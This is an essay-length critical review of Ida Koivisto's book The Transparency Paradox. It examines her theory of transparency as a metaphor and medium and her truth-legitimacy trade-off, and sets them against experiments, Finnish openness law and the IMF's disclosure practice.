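# Ida Koivisto's The Transparency Paradox: Questioning an Ideal

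## The book's question and its account of transparency as a metaphor of seeing

*The Transparency Paradox* (2022), a work of legal and social theory by Ida Koivisto, a public law scholar at the University of Helsinki, examines the ideal of transparency. This ideal holds that power should be open to view so that the people subject to it can understand and control it. States, international organisations and private companies all invoke transparency, and very few people say they oppose it. Koivisto asks why the ideal is so persuasive and whether it can do what its supporters expect.

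Koivisto starts from transparency's promise of immediate seeing and understanding, which would let citizens look into the state and find out for themselves what goes on there. In her view, the modern demand for transparency rests on the premise that the truth about government gives people good reason to accept it, so a government that shows the truth will also gain legitimacy. She thinks this premise is false. She argues that transparency can supply either truth or legitimacy (here, people's actual acceptance of power) but not both, because it is mainly a tool for creating appearances. She calls this the truth-legitimacy trade-off.

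The book has nine chapters in three parts. "The Opacity of Transparency" covers the concept itself: the metaphor, the idea that transparency is a medium, and the effects of looking and of knowing that others look. "The Promise of Transparency" begins with how people manage the impressions they make in ordinary life, then turns to power and law. "The Reality of Transparency" follows the word from legal practice into global governance and technology companies, and closes with a chapter on the trade-off. Koivisto draws on social philosophy, cultural and media studies, and legal scholarship. *(In)visible European government* (Hillebrandt, Leino-Sandberg and Koivisto, 2024) later examines the same ideal in the European Union.

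### From good administration to transparency

The project goes back to a criticism of Koivisto's 2011 doctoral thesis. The thesis analysed the concept of good administration, including its international side, but left out the debate on global administrative law, a field whose scholars look for administrative-law principles in decision-making beyond the state. Kaarlo Tuori, the Finnish legal theorist before whom she defended the thesis, thought the omission unjustified. Koivisto (2021), in *Miksi läpinäkyvyyden ihanne globalisoituu?* ("Why is the ideal of transparency globalising?"), recalls that she disputed the point at the time. But she kept thinking about it, and she went to New York University, where the debate had begun, to study the field.

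A postdoctoral project on the ideal of transparency in global administrative law followed from 2015 to 2018, with the European University Institute and the Academy of Finland. As the plans changed, global administrative law gradually lost its central place in the work, but two questions remained: why people use the metaphor of transparency for certain social and legal practices, and why the ideal became so popular outside those practices.

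*The anatomy of transparency* (Koivisto, 2016) already contained much of the later theory. In it, Koivisto complained that the word had become prominent without enough conceptual analysis and now seemed self-justifying. She argued that the metaphor takes its authority from the basic experience of being able to see, although others can manipulate how much we see. She also argued that the approving sense of the word conceals a performance, which she described using theatrical imagery. She took the disapproving sense, as when we "see through" somebody, to refer to a failed self-presentation, which may bring shame.

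In *Towards Critical Transparency Studies* (2019), Koivisto reviewed *Transparency, Society and Subjectivity*, a collection edited by the philosophers Emmanuel Alloa and Dieter Thomä. Koivisto's book belongs to the field named in the review's title, critical transparency studies, which examines transparency as an idea with its own history and side effects and does not assume that it cures secrecy. She recommended the collection warmly, and Alloa's chapter in it became one of her main sources. In *Thinking inside the box* (2020), she extended the claim about performance to automated decision-making.

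### The word beside "publicity"

The word "transparency" is much older than the political slogan. *The ambivalence of transparency* (Prokopijević, 2026) traces it to the Greek *diaphanês*, "to appear through", by way of the Latin *transparens*, coined in the twelfth century. On Alloa's reading, Aristotle held that a transparent medium such as air or water both lets vision through and causes something to appear. The use of transparency as a metaphor for perceiving other people directly also dates from antiquity. *A History of Ideological Transparency* traces this metaphor up to the eighteenth century, when an individualist version emerged with the spread of commodity production.

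Koivisto dates the ideal of transparent government to the Enlightenment at the latest, and traces it to citizens' frustration with royal courts that were theatrical, remote and secretive. Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Jeremy Bentham, both influenced by optics, used the word "transparency" alongside "publicity", which was the more common term at the time and dominated the debate long afterwards. Finnish and other Nordic law still mostly uses the term "publicity" for public access to official documents and proceedings.

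Rousseau and Bentham wanted somewhat different things. Marchili (2016), in *Rousseau e l'ideale della trasparenza*, finds the first modern version of the ideal in Rousseau and describes it as a moral demand that people be what they appear to be. In Prokopijević's summary, Rousseau dreamed of citizens whose hearts would communicate directly, without distorting representation. Bentham cared about inspection, and his maxim was "The more strictly we are watched, the better we behave." Muffato (2026), in *Dalle origini illuministiche alla comunicazione commerciale online*, ties Rousseau's notion to authenticity and Bentham's to control, and treats Kant's principle of publicity as a third notion. The division is not perfectly clean, because Rousseau also wanted those who hold executive power to act only under the eyes of the lawgiver. He wrote this in his advice on the government of Poland, which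 Baume (2018) quotes in *Publicity and Transparency*.

Publicity is also described through visual imagery. Baume points out that Bentham explained it as "exposure" before the eyes of the public and wrote of its light "shining in full splendour".

### Understanding as seeing

Nobody can literally look through an administration. When people call one transparent they mean that it is, so to speak, *as if* transparent, and Koivisto explains the "as if" with the theory of George Lakoff and Mark Johnson. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) they argued that people grasp abstract things by way of concrete ones. A metaphor works, Koivisto adds, when the abstract thing resembles the concrete one in some central respect. In this case the concrete thing is a view through a window, and the link is the habit of treating understanding as a kind of seeing. ("I see what you mean" is about comprehension, not eyesight.)

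The word "transparency" therefore works on two levels, which Koivisto describes in the vocabulary of signs in *The Digital Rear Window* (2021). On the first level, it means literally seeing through something. On the second, it is a metaphor for access to reliable information. Speakers shift between the levels without noticing, and so give the information the certainty they associate with eyesight.

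The borrowed certainty matters because it seems to make other people's accounts unnecessary. Someone standing at a window does not need another person to describe the street. Applied to government, the image suggests that citizens can watch for themselves and no longer have to rely on what officials tell them. Koivisto sums up the promise this way: if I see with my own eyes what happens in the chambers of power, I can act to change it, and I need no reasons or explanations from anybody. In an interview for the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Can transparency make automated decision-making understandable?*, she described this as a preference for firsthand over secondhand knowledge.

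Koivisto calls transparency and trust antonyms, although reformers usually expect transparency to produce trust. She cites the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who places trust in a state between knowing and not knowing. A person who can see everything has no need to trust. This seems right about perfect visibility, but a citizen who can check a few of an official's statements and finds them accurate may well have better grounds for believing the others.

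People understand the image of a window at once, so they also approve of transparency before anyone has defined it. Koivisto describes transparency as a normative concept because saying that it exists already suggests that it should. She counts it among what the public administration scholars Christopher Pollitt and Peter Hupe call "magic concepts", terms that are fashionable, apply to almost anything and seem to have everyone's agreement. *The Transparency Paradox* links the word's success to the belief that transparency is good in itself and to the growing difficulty of saying what it means. An institution without a transparency policy now seems to have something to hide.

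### Why the window is not neutral

Lawyers and policymakers generally treat transparency as a tool against secrecy and ask how to get more of it. Koivisto draws on media and cultural studies to treat it as a medium, something that stands between a viewer and an object and affects how the object appears. It is an unusual medium because people tend not to think of it as one. The cultural theorist Clare Birchall writes that people regard transparency as "merely the invisible medium through which content is brought to our attention". Alloa calls it "a medium without qualities" and sums up the paradox as "mediated immediacy", meaning that something in between gives the viewer a sense of direct contact.

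Koivisto explains how this can happen with an example from the anthropologist Mattijs van de Port. People comment on photographs and painted portraits of themselves, saying that a picture is unflattering or that the likeness is striking. Van de Port argues that such remarks make no sense in front of a mirror, because people see themselves there, not an image. Yet the mirror does present an image, and it is the mirror that makes the image flat and reversed. Koivisto thinks transparency benefits from the same oversight. We assume that we are looking at the government itself, so we do not comment on how accurately transparency has presented it.

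Van de Port perhaps overstates the case, since shoppers do complain about fitting-room mirrors. But they complain once they begin to suspect the mirror, which fits Koivisto's further point that a viewer can learn to notice a medium. In her own example, from television, an actor turns and speaks to the audience, and viewers become aware of a rule they had followed without knowing it, that actors behave as if no one were watching.

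Koivisto's core argument against the neutrality of transparency is that every medium selects, highlights and omits according to its own conventions, so transparency does too if it is a medium. This alone doesn't show that transparency does more than frame its object. A window frame also selects what we see, but the street outside still exists and looks roughly as it does through the glass. Koivisto needs a reason to think that government differs from a street in this respect.

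### Icono-ambivalence

Koivisto's reason is that government does not look like anything. From this she develops the concept of icono-ambivalence, which means that transparency involves distrust of images but cannot do without them. She concedes that the term may sound strange or unclear, but says she has not come up with a better one.

People who demand transparency start from distrust. They speak of lifting a veil, opening a curtain or taking off a mask, and they assume that the truth will show itself once nothing blocks the view. Koivisto calls this side of transparency iconoclastic, after the breakers of religious images, because it treats every facade and official picture as an obstacle. It is the ideology of transparency, the part that appears in speeches.

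There is often nothing to see when the veil is lifted, because the exercise of public authority, the use of public money and the law itself are abstractions. They are social constructions with no visible form. In a few cases, such as the computer code behind an automated decision, there is something to look at, but looking at it does not necessarily help anyone understand.

So officials have to create something for people to see, such as documents, statistics, plans, maps and reports that represent the activity of governing. This means that transparency again involves telling as well as showing. This is its iconophilic, or image-loving, side, which Koivisto regards as a practical necessity rather than a lapse from the ideal. Much of what we call transparency consists of such constructions. The two sides recall Aristotle's account of the transparent medium, which both lets vision through and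 makes something appear.

To consider what would make one of these constructions faithful, Koivisto uses the legal scholar Richard Sherwin's distinction between two kinds of imitation, or *mimesis*. The first copies an appearance, so a photograph of a person is good if it looks like the person. The second illustrates an idea that has no appearance to copy, and Sherwin calls such images aniconic. Representations of government are mostly of this second kind since, as Koivisto remarks, one cannot take a photograph of power. She then asks whether we can speak of loyal imitation at all when the object has no visual form.

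A representation can be tested for accuracy even if it resembles nothing, however. An auditor can compare a table of public spending with the payments and find it wrong. Koivisto's worry still holds in a narrower form, because the reader of the table usually cannot make that comparison, does not know what its compilers left out, and has to wonder how far they were serving themselves. Van de Port uses the phrase "chagrin over mediation" for the resulting discontent that representations are all we have. He observes that even anthropologists, who hold that people construct their realities culturally, still behave as though this were not so. In Koivisto's view, the ideology of transparency draws on this wish for something behind the representations.

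### A glass wall and a website

Georgia's glass-fronted police stations illustrate both sides. The country had been notorious for corruption before the Rose Revolution of 2003, and it put up the stations in 2009 as a measure against it. Prokopijević cites them as a practical application of the ideal. A passer-by can look in and see officers at their desks and visitors at the counter, without relying on anyone's depiction of them. But they will learn almost nothing by looking about whether the police drop cases against well-connected suspects, or where the budget goes.

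Suppose the same force publishes its accounts, its crime figures and the number of complaints it has upheld on a website. The passer-by can find answers to many more questions there, but only because somebody chose what to count and under which headings. Koivisto treats websites as a typical case of as-if transparency, since we tend to consider an organisation with an informative site more transparent than one that has no site or hides its information well.

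Koivisto says that the more construction there is, the more reason people have to suspect impression management, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for efforts to control how others see us. But she also warns against thinking the iconoclastic side, such as the glass building, more innocent, because someone planned that too. An architect decides which rooms face the street, for example. A glass facade is also an image of openness, whatever happens behind it, and Koivisto describes glass walls and roofs in government buildings as a material symbol of the metaphor and its literal meaning at once. The website may also remove a real barrier if it includes minutes that used to be kept in a locked archive. This suggests that the two sides of icono-ambivalence are better understood as aspects of almost any transparency practice than as two separate kinds of practice.

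The claim that governance is invisible is most convincing for government as a whole. It is less convincing for a tax assessment or a signed contract. Officials exercised power by writing these documents, rather than producing them to depict power for an audience, so a citizen who obtains a copy comes close to seeing the exercise of power itself. Koivisto counts most documents among the constructed appearances, but she writes that governance is too abstract to appear "at least in its totality", which leaves room for seeing parts of it. The citizen still faces the serious difficulties of finding the document that matters and knowing how to read it, but neither arises because the object lacks a visible form.

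### Does the metaphor govern the practice?

One objection to this analysis is that words can lose their connection to the imagery behind them. People call assets "liquid" without thinking of fluids, and perhaps an official who promises transparency means only that the ministry will publish its contracts. If so, analyzing windows and veils would explain the word but little about the practices it names. Koivisto devotes a section to this objection, "Transparency Essentialism or Contingent Signifiers?", where essentialism is the mistake of supposing that a name reveals the nature of the thing.

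In her 2021 Finnish article, Koivisto replies briefly. She grants that calling a practice transparent perhaps doesn't show that it follows the logic of seeing in every respect, then says that little would change if we spoke of openness or honesty instead. She immediately adds that we rarely reproach people for being open or honest in the way we reproach them for being transparent ("I can see right through you"), and that this is true in English as well as Finnish.

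These two remarks are in tension, because if the choice of word makes little difference, we cannot learn much from a peculiarity of the word "transparent".

This difficulty affects some parts of the theory more than others. Icono-ambivalence hardly depends on vocabulary. Anyone who wants to show the public how an administration works has to produce some representation of it, whether they call this transparency, openness or publicity, and Bentham's talk of light and eyes suggests that people hoped for direct sight from publicity too. The glass police stations also support this part of the theory, since their builders took the metaphor literally enough to choose a building material by it. The difficulty is more serious for the observation about reproach, from which Koivisto infers that people value transparency only when someone has planned and controlled it. That inference needs more support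 than a fact about how we use one adjective.

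## The argument that transparency gives either truth or legitimacy

Koivisto's main argument starts from the contrast between praising a ministry as transparent and reproaching somebody with "you are so transparent". People may also direct this reproach at politicians, celebrities and institutions whose image fails to convince. Koivisto adds that we seem to mind the clumsiness as well as the pretence, since we tend to think that people with hidden aims should at least hide them skilfully. In January 2021 she applied the theme to current politics in a blog post, "How is transparency performed?", about public access to Prime Minister Sanna Marin's emails.

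Koivisto uses sociology to explain what goes wrong in a failed act. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), Goffman described ordinary encounters in theatrical terms. A waiter is courteous to guests in the dining room (the front stage) and grumbles about them in the kitchen (backstage). The guests' impression depends both on what the waiter does in front of them and on the kitchen door staying shut. This is impression management, and it need not involve lying, since the waiter may sincerely want the guests to enjoy their dinner.

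Koivisto thinks institutions do the same, because they too want to look good. A parliament can hold a public debate on a bill that the party leaders settled in private. The comparison with people is imperfect because a ministry cannot feel ashamed, but it can suffer strategic failure, which Koivisto also counts among the costs of a failed act. For example, a negotiating position loses its value when it is leaked. The more important difference is that the people inside an institution have different interests. An auditor or an opposition councillor may gain from showing what the minister would rather hide, which is one reason information leaks.

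Koivisto concludes from impression management that transparency is performative, meaning that transparency practices create an appearance and do not merely uncover something that would look the same without anyone's involvement.

### The steps of the argument

Put in order, the reasoning in Koivisto's 2021 article is this:

1. People and institutions try to control how they appear, and usually want to look good.
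2. We value transparency only when somebody has planned and controlled it.
3. Whoever controls it leaves out what would spoil the impression, so the public gets the truth that the controller allows it to see.
4. When control fails, the public may see more, but some of it will probably be damaging, so approval seldom follows.
5. Transparency therefore yields legitimacy or truth, but not both.

Suppose a town council publishes the minutes of a meeting about a new road. Knowing that journalists will read them, the clerk includes the vote and the reasons for it but leaves out a councillor's remark that the contractor is an old friend. Residents read the minutes and feel reassured. Then a recording of the meeting gets out, and residents learn about the friendship and think less of the council. Both disclosures let the public see into the council, but only the minutes, which the clerk had filtered,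 made people more willing to accept the decision.

There is some reason to expect exposure to be damaging. An institution that cares about its image has probably already published the flattering material, so what remains hidden is likely to be worse than average. But this is only a tendency, because officials also keep things secret to protect someone's privacy, to comply with the law, or out of habit, and some of that material would reflect well on them. Moving from "seldom" in the fourth step to "never" in the conclusion therefore needs further argument. And a filtered disclosure can still contain some truth. The steps support a claim about degree, that tighter control tends to bring more acceptance and less of the truth.

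### Leaks

Leaks are Koivisto's main example of transparency without control. In her view, access laws let the state manage its own visibility, and leaks disrupt this. Koivisto writes that when secret or unfinished documents reach the public without the government's involvement, transparency increases, but we have to assume that acceptance does not. She mentions Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who gave military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks; Julian Assange, its founder; and Edward Snowden, who gave journalists documents about US National Security Agency surveillance. Her Finnish example is a *Helsingin Sanomat* newspaper article of 16 December 2017, which drew on documents about the Finnish Defence Forces' signals intelligence centre. According to its headline, hardly anyone knew what the centre did.

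These cases are strong evidence that a leak can reveal things official channels would not have released, but weaker evidence about approval. Koivisto presents the absence of approval as an assumption, not a finding, and famous leaks are famous largely because they hurt somebody. Few people remember a leak that showed officials to be careful and honest. Whistleblowing makes the fourth step look even better supported than it is, because whistleblowers disclose wrongdoing, which is damaging from the start.

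The legal scholar David Pozen has argued that leaks can sometimes help a government. As summarized in *Do We Really Care Who Opened the Door?* (Mackeviciute 2019), a master's thesis at Central European University, he reasons that people do not think the government intended a leak, so they take the information as genuine, and their trust may rise if it contains nothing very bad. This reverses Koivisto's expectation but relies on the same psychology, since people believe the good news because the government does not visibly control it. It also gives officials a motive to stage a leak. Koivisto cites an article by Pozen on why the American government both condemns and condones unlawful disclosure, and an official who quietly passes a document to a friendly reporter is also managing impressions.

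A genuine leak also gives the public a filtered view. Snowden chose what to take, and journalists then decided which parts to print. Koivisto's own theory implies this, since it treats transparency as a medium and holds that every medium involves selection. The contrast between controlled and uncontrolled transparency is therefore between control by the institution and control by somebody else, who may want the institution to look bad.

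### Who values planned transparency?

The claim that we value transparency only when somebody has planned it depends on who "we" are. People whose secrets come out dislike it, but those who learn the secrets may be delighted. *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* won a Pulitzer Prize in 2014 for their reporting on Snowden's documents, which suggests that many people valued the exposure highly, even though it made them think less of the NSA.

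The everyday use of "transparent" as a reproach does not settle the matter, because the word probably has a different sense there. Someone who calls an excuse transparent objects to the excuse, not to being able to see through it, and would hardly be happier if it had fooled them. People who are easy to read but have nothing to hide are not usually reproached for it. Koivisto's point about clumsiness is partly right, since a feeble lie can be insulting in a way that a good one is not, but people also blame skilful liars once they find out.

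Koivisto could drop the claim about what we value and lose little, because her trade-off requires only that people seldom approve of an institution as a result of its secrets coming out, however much they welcome the exposure. This narrower claim does not depend on an adjective's double meaning, and researchers can test it.

### Accuracy and completeness

A filtered account is incomplete, but it can still be accurate. If a hospital publishes its correct infection rate but doesn't mention its shortage of nurses, the public still learns the true infection rate. Koivisto herself quotes the legal scholar Gary Watt, who writes that an image "can sometimes be the most reliable knowledge we have of the thing".

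Koivisto's wording in the 2021 article suggests that she has completeness in mind. She puts "truer" in quotation marks when she describes what people see after control fails, and she speaks of access to a more varied reality. On this reading, the trade-off is more plausible but less dramatic, because no account of a government is complete.

The objection does not remove her worry, however. Suppose the hospital publishes infection rates only for its five best wards. Every figure is correct, but readers still form a false belief about the hospital. An omission matters if the missing information would change a reader's conclusion, and an institution managing its image has good reason to leave such information out. But many omissions would not change the conclusion. A ministry that blacks out the home addresses in a file has filtered the truth without misleading anyone about the decision.

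### Acceptance and good reason

"Legitimacy" can mean that people accept power or that they have good reason to accept it. Koivisto's Finnish name for the trade-off uses the word *hyväksyttävyys*, literally "acceptability", which fits either meaning. But her argument is about people's actual attitudes. She says that exposure hardly brings greater acceptance or esteem, and impression management affects what people think, whether or not they have good grounds for it.

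If legitimacy means good reason to accept power, transparency does not force a choice between truth and legitimacy. Suppose a leak reveals that the police have been illegally tapping journalists' phones. People become less accepting of the police, but they already had poor reason to accept what the police were doing, and the leak only let them know it. A reassuring annual report that omitted the tapping would have kept acceptance high without making the police deserve it.

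Koivisto attacks the belief that the truth about government is the key to its legitimacy. That belief is largely about whether people have good reason to accept their government. A defender of transparency can grant that people often dislike what they learn and still hold that their acceptance is worth little if it depends on their not knowing. Koivisto's argument does count heavily against the hope that openness will make governments popular, which reformers often use to persuade officials to adopt transparency. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, describe the expectation of greater perceived legitimacy as a common motive for opening up procedures.

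Koivisto claims that uncontrolled exposure hardly ever brings *direct* acceptance, but it may still lead to actual acceptance over time. A scandal may lead to resignations and better rules, and ten years later people may trust the reformed institution more than they would have trusted the old one.

### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested the link between openness and actual acceptance, mostly with vignette experiments. Participants read a short description of an invented case, different groups get different versions, and the researchers compare the answers. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, used decisions that representatives took about schools. They varied how much people learned about the decision-making and measured how willing they were to accept the procedure. (The journal *Governance* published a later version in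 2014.)

Learning the reasoning behind a decision made people more willing to accept how the representatives had reached it. The representatives could achieve this by deciding in private and carefully explaining the decision afterwards, which the researchers call transparency in rationale. Full openness, or "fishbowl transparency", worked better than this only when people saw respectful and rational argument.

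These results fit Koivisto's account of controlled disclosure rather well, although they seem at first to contradict her because transparency generated legitimacy. Most of that legitimacy came from a justification that officials write after a private meeting, which is about as controlled as disclosure can be. The experiments do not test the other half of the trade-off, truth. Participants had no independent facts against which to check the explanation, so an honest justification and a well-written evasion could have had the same effect.

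The result for good deliberation is harder for Koivisto to explain, because those participants both saw more of the process and accepted it more readily. She could reply that politicians who argue in front of an audience are performing too. But she would then need a way to tell controlled from uncontrolled transparency without relying on the outcome. In the 2021 article, she says that even the seemingly innocent removal of obstacles to sight must be planned, or the promised acceptance would not follow. If acceptance is the evidence of control, no experiment could produce a counterexample.

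Planned openness can also backfire. De Fine Licht's 2014 dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, drew on five experiments and concluded that transparency can raise perceived legitimacy but can also lower it, most notably in decisions about life and death, such as healthcare priorities, where officials have to say which patients will not get a treatment. She also found that giving people mainly justifications can work as well as more demanding kinds of transparency, or better. In her experiment with 1,032 participants, reported in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), the effect again depended on the policy area. Control therefore helps officials win acceptance but does not guarantee it, because some truths are unwelcome however carefully they are presented.

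None of these experiments included a leak. Mackeviciute added one. Her participants read a newspaper-style article about a city council's decision. One group learned only the decision. Three others also read the same account of how the council had reached it, but one of them learned that the council had shared the information voluntarily, another that somebody had leaked it, and the last nothing about its source. In a first trial, with 136 Americans and a nine-cent tax on plastic bags, she found no significant differences. The main experiment had 211 Lithuanian participants and concerned a new park that a real estate company had proposed. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

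| | Source not given | Council shared it | Somebody leaked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 4.97 | 4.74 | 4.01 |
| Trustworthiness of the council | 4.66 | 4.43 | 3.96 |
| Legitimacy of the decision | 5.41 | 5.26 | 4.90 |

The leak clearly lowered the ratings for fairness and trustworthiness. The evidence on the decision itself is weaker, because the difference was not significant across all four groups and reached the usual threshold only when Mackeviciute compared the leak group with the group that had no information about the source. The sample also over-represented young and highly educated people.

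Even so, this is the closest available test of Koivisto's claim about exposure, and it supports her conclusion, though for a different reason. She expects leaks to reduce approval because they reveal damaging things. Here the facts were identical in all three versions, and people who read about a leak did not judge the company's part in the decision more harshly than the others did. They seem to have rated the council lower because it had withheld something. The test gave less support to the other half of the trade-off, since voluntary disclosure did not measurably raise approval of the council. Mackeviciute suggests that Lithuanians may already regard openness as an obligation and see no reason to reward it.

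Transparency may add little legitimacy when people care about the result. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that people's acceptance of a decision depends far more on whether they like the outcome than on how the authorities made it, without denying that people value fair procedures. If they are right, a council that wants to close a popular school will gain little acceptance by explaining its reasoning, whether the account is frank or polished. This argument applies to single decisions, and an institution's general reputation may depend more on how it behaves over the years.

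### "Either-or" and "partly"

Koivisto's thesis has a strict version and a weaker one. The publisher's abstract of her book gives the strict version, an "either-or logic". In the 2021 article, she mostly treats the trade-off as a matter of degree, where controlled transparency can win more acceptance and uncontrolled transparency gives access to a fuller reality. Near the end of the article, though, she finds it hard to imagine any transparency practice that does not rest on the trade-off. Her claim there is very wide in scope, but it does not make truth and legitimacy strictly incompatible.

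Koivisto returned to the thesis in November 2025, in her speech on receiving a Finnish legal prize named after the minister K. G. Idman. *Läpinäkyvyys luo hyväksyttävyyttä tai totuutta, kumpaa haluamme?* ("Transparency creates legitimacy or truth, which do we want?") (Koivisto, 2025) describes the acceptability of power and the revelation of truth as *partly* exclusive of each other. The title still offers a choice between the two, but "partly" makes the thesis easier to defend. A single case in which officials showed more of their conduct and won more acceptance would refute the strict version, and the experiment on good deliberation comes close to being such a case. "Partly" also suits the term "trade-off" better, since people who make a trade-off usually give up some of one good to get some of another.

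Few supporters of transparency would deny that some disclosures embarrass governments, so the weaker version is informative only if it predicts when truth and acceptance will conflict. In Koivisto's theory, they conflict when the institution has something to hide that would change people's minds. The experiments suggest other factors, such as the subject of the decision and whether people know that somebody kept the information from them.

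In the speech, Koivisto also uses the thesis to help explain a problem in Finland. The country is proud of its tradition of public access, yet the Parliamentary Ombudsman has noted in several annual reports that authorities keep having problems answering requests for information. Koivisto grants that there must be several causes, but suspects that the conflict between truth and acceptance is one of them. If so, we would expect authorities to be slower with requests for embarrassing documents than with equally laborious requests for harmless ones, whereas a shortage of staff would delay both.

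## The argument applied to access laws, global institutions and algorithms

Koivisto thinks transparency promises legitimacy in two ways, and requests under rules about access to official information can involve either. For example, a journalist might ask a Finnish ministry for its travel bills to check on people in power. Koivisto calls the justification for this request the democratic rationality of transparency. A father might ask his municipality why it refused his family a benefit, to find out whether the decision was lawful. She calls the justification for his request the public law rationality in her book and the administrative rationality in her 2021 article.

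The book applies these ideas to global governance, technology companies, algorithms and access to documents. The detail on Finnish law, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the mining industry comes from Koivisto's articles.

### Being watched and being given reasons

The democratic rationality comes from the social contract tradition of Thomas Hobbes and John Locke. On this view, the governed delegate power to rulers and may take it back. The governed need to know how rulers use that power so that they can judge whether to replace them. Transparency is also supposed to prevent abuse, because people who know that others may be watching behave in ways that would survive inspection. Koivisto cites Bentham's maxim about watching, and Michel Foucault, who described in *Discipline and Punish* how the possibility of being observed leads people to discipline themselves.

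The public law rationality starts from the fact that nobody has signed a social contract. People are subject to tax offices and licensing boards whoever wins the election. An authority can still give a person grounds to accept a decision by explaining the decision's legal basis, how it applied the law to the case, and what the person can do if they disagree. The explanation works like a legal argument and is meant to persuade the person rather than deter the official. Koivisto admits that the two rationalities are less separate than she makes them look, and that both assume a democratic state under the rule of law.

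Koivisto's own work reveals a weakness in the claim about prevention. Koivisto (2016), in *The IMF and the “Transparency Turn”*, cites the legal scholars Megan Donaldson and Benedict Kingsbury, who warn that an institution afraid of criticism may avoid recording some information or pass it on informally. An official who expects a file to become public may behave better, or may just write less in it. The file looks clean in both cases, so an outsider can't easily tell which happened.

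Reasons also fit awkwardly with the metaphor of the window, which was supposed to make explanations unnecessary. Koivisto connects the two by linking understanding with seeing. It seems to me more natural to say that the legal practice of giving reasons never depended on direct sight. If so, her criticism of mediated immediacy does little to weaken that practice, and the important questions are whether the stated reasons are the real ones and whether a court can check them.

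### Finnish access law

Finland protects publicity as a constitutional right, in the same section as freedom of expression. Koivisto points out that section 12(2) of the constitution gives everyone access only to *public* documents and recordings. The Act on the Openness of Government Activities of 1999 contained 35 grounds for secrecy when she wrote in 2021. Officials also have to apply presumptions for or against disclosure, and clauses that make secrecy depend on the harm disclosure would cause. She concludes that openness legislation is, despite its name, largely a way of managing secrecy.

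A person concerned in a case may have a right to see documents that the general public may not. A father can therefore read papers about his family that a journalist can't, and Koivisto infers that the public law rationality reaches further than the democratic one. It reaches further into a single case, but the father doesn't learn from those papers whether the municipality treats other families the same way.

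Reformers have proposed changes since 2021, but the 1999 act remains the basis of the system. *Julkisuuslain ajantasaistaminen* ("Updating the openness act"; Leppävirta, Mäntylä and Jartti, 2023) sets out a Ministry of Justice working group's proposal for a new, clearer act with a wider scope. The group was not asked to review the grounds for secrecy systematically, though many who commented on the proposal wanted such a review. In May 2026, the government was proposing to amend the 1999 act to keep some documents secret for longer, to protect international relations, national security and defence. The Finnish journalists' union, Journalistiliitto, describes the list of affected provisions as very broad in its statement *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle muutoksista mm. poliisilakiin ja julkisuuslakiin* (2026).

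Lawmakers also determine what counts as an official document. *Laki valtioneuvostosta annetun lain muuttamisesta*, the Finnish parliament's amendment to the law on the government, creates an archive for papers of ministers and their advisers that are not "authority documents" under the openness act. The act does not cover these papers, whether or not there are grounds for keeping them secret.

All this supports Koivisto's claim that the state regulates its own visibility, but it's less clear that legal control is the same as impression management. The clerk who tidies up a council's minutes can leave out whatever looks bad, but an official who refuses a request under the act needs a ground that parliament has approved, and embarrassment isn't one. The requester can also appeal to a court. The law therefore lets officials withhold some information, but it also limits their ability to do so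 just to look good.

How well the act restricts authorities depends on practice. In her 2025 speech, Koivisto describes a gap between aims and practices, and points to the extensive case law and the ombudsman's criticism. An authority that answers late can keep a document out of the news for months without having to justify secrecy. The act also helps only people who know what to ask for. Pozen distinguishes shallow secrets, where people know that somebody is withholding something, from deep secrets, whose existence they don't suspect. A journalist can contest a refusal to release a known report, but will probably never request one that no one has mentioned.

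### From confidential adviser to the "new norm"

International law used to have little room for transparency, since states negotiated in confidence. International organisations have since acquired powers that resemble those of national administrations, but no global electorate can remove these organisations, and no global openness act exists. Koivisto therefore argues that only the public law rationality is available in global governance, meaning that institutions can give reasons for what they do. She worries that transparency then justifies power without giving people any control over it, and that it may become a kind of "light democracy".

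Koivisto's main case is the IMF, which lends to countries in economic difficulty and reviews its members' economic policies. She says most of its Executive Board used to regard the Fund as something like a central bank that needed little outside evaluation. The Fund saw itself as a trusted adviser, so it kept its advice confidential, but it wanted its members to be more open. After the Mexican crisis of 1994–95, and especially during the Asian crisis of 1997–98, it promoted transparency as a way to prevent such crises. It published codes on fiscal transparency in 1998 and on monetary and financial policy in 1999. The codes were formally voluntary, but a developing country might have to meet transparency standards to get a loan.

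Critics accused the Fund of hypocrisy because it did not apply these demands to itself. It then opened up gradually. Reports on its "Article IV consultations", the regular meetings at which its staff discuss a country's economic policy with the authorities, were private until 1997, when the Fund began publishing summaries with the country's consent. In January 2001, the board adopted its first formal decision on a transparency policy. From 2004, publication was "voluntary but presumed", meaning the Fund would publish unless the country objected. In 2009, the Fund adopted a general principle that it would strive to publish documents promptly unless there were strong and specific reasons not to. Koivisto dates the idea of transparency as the Fund's "new norm" from that year.

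The IMF (2015) reported that it published over 90 percent of its country documents and policy papers "while remaining a trusted advisor to its members". In April 2013, civil society organisations had called the Fund less transparent than other international financial institutions, according to FreedomInfo's page *International Monetary Fund*. Neither the Fund's board meetings nor its consultations were public when Koivisto wrote.

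The number of published documents also says little about their content. The Fund's rules allowed deletions for material that could disturb markets or reveal policy plans too early, but not for material that was merely awkward politically. Koivisto gives these figures from the Fund's reviews:

| Period | Published staff reports with deletions |
|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | 14% |
| 2006–2008 | 10% |
| 2012 | 17% |

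The 2005 review found that the deletions made reports somewhat less candid in about 60 percent of cases and significantly altered a key message in only 5 percent. The Fund classed changes that stretched the rules as "gray zone" corrections. These were more common in reports on countries with their own seat on the board or a large share of the Fund's quotas, which determine voting power. The review also mentioned anecdotal evidence that some publications had been timed to coincide with a bank holiday or to avoid an election campaign.

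I think this is good evidence that official disclosure filters the truth, but it complicates the account of who does the filtering. Governments had reason to remove sensitive passages about their own economies, while the Fund had reason to keep the reports accurate because its credibility in the markets depended on them. We know about the deletions because the Fund counted them and published the results, which was also controlled disclosure, though not especially flattering. The case is much weaker evidence about legitimacy, since Koivisto describes what the Fund hoped to gain from transparency but does not measure whether people accepted the Fund more afterwards.

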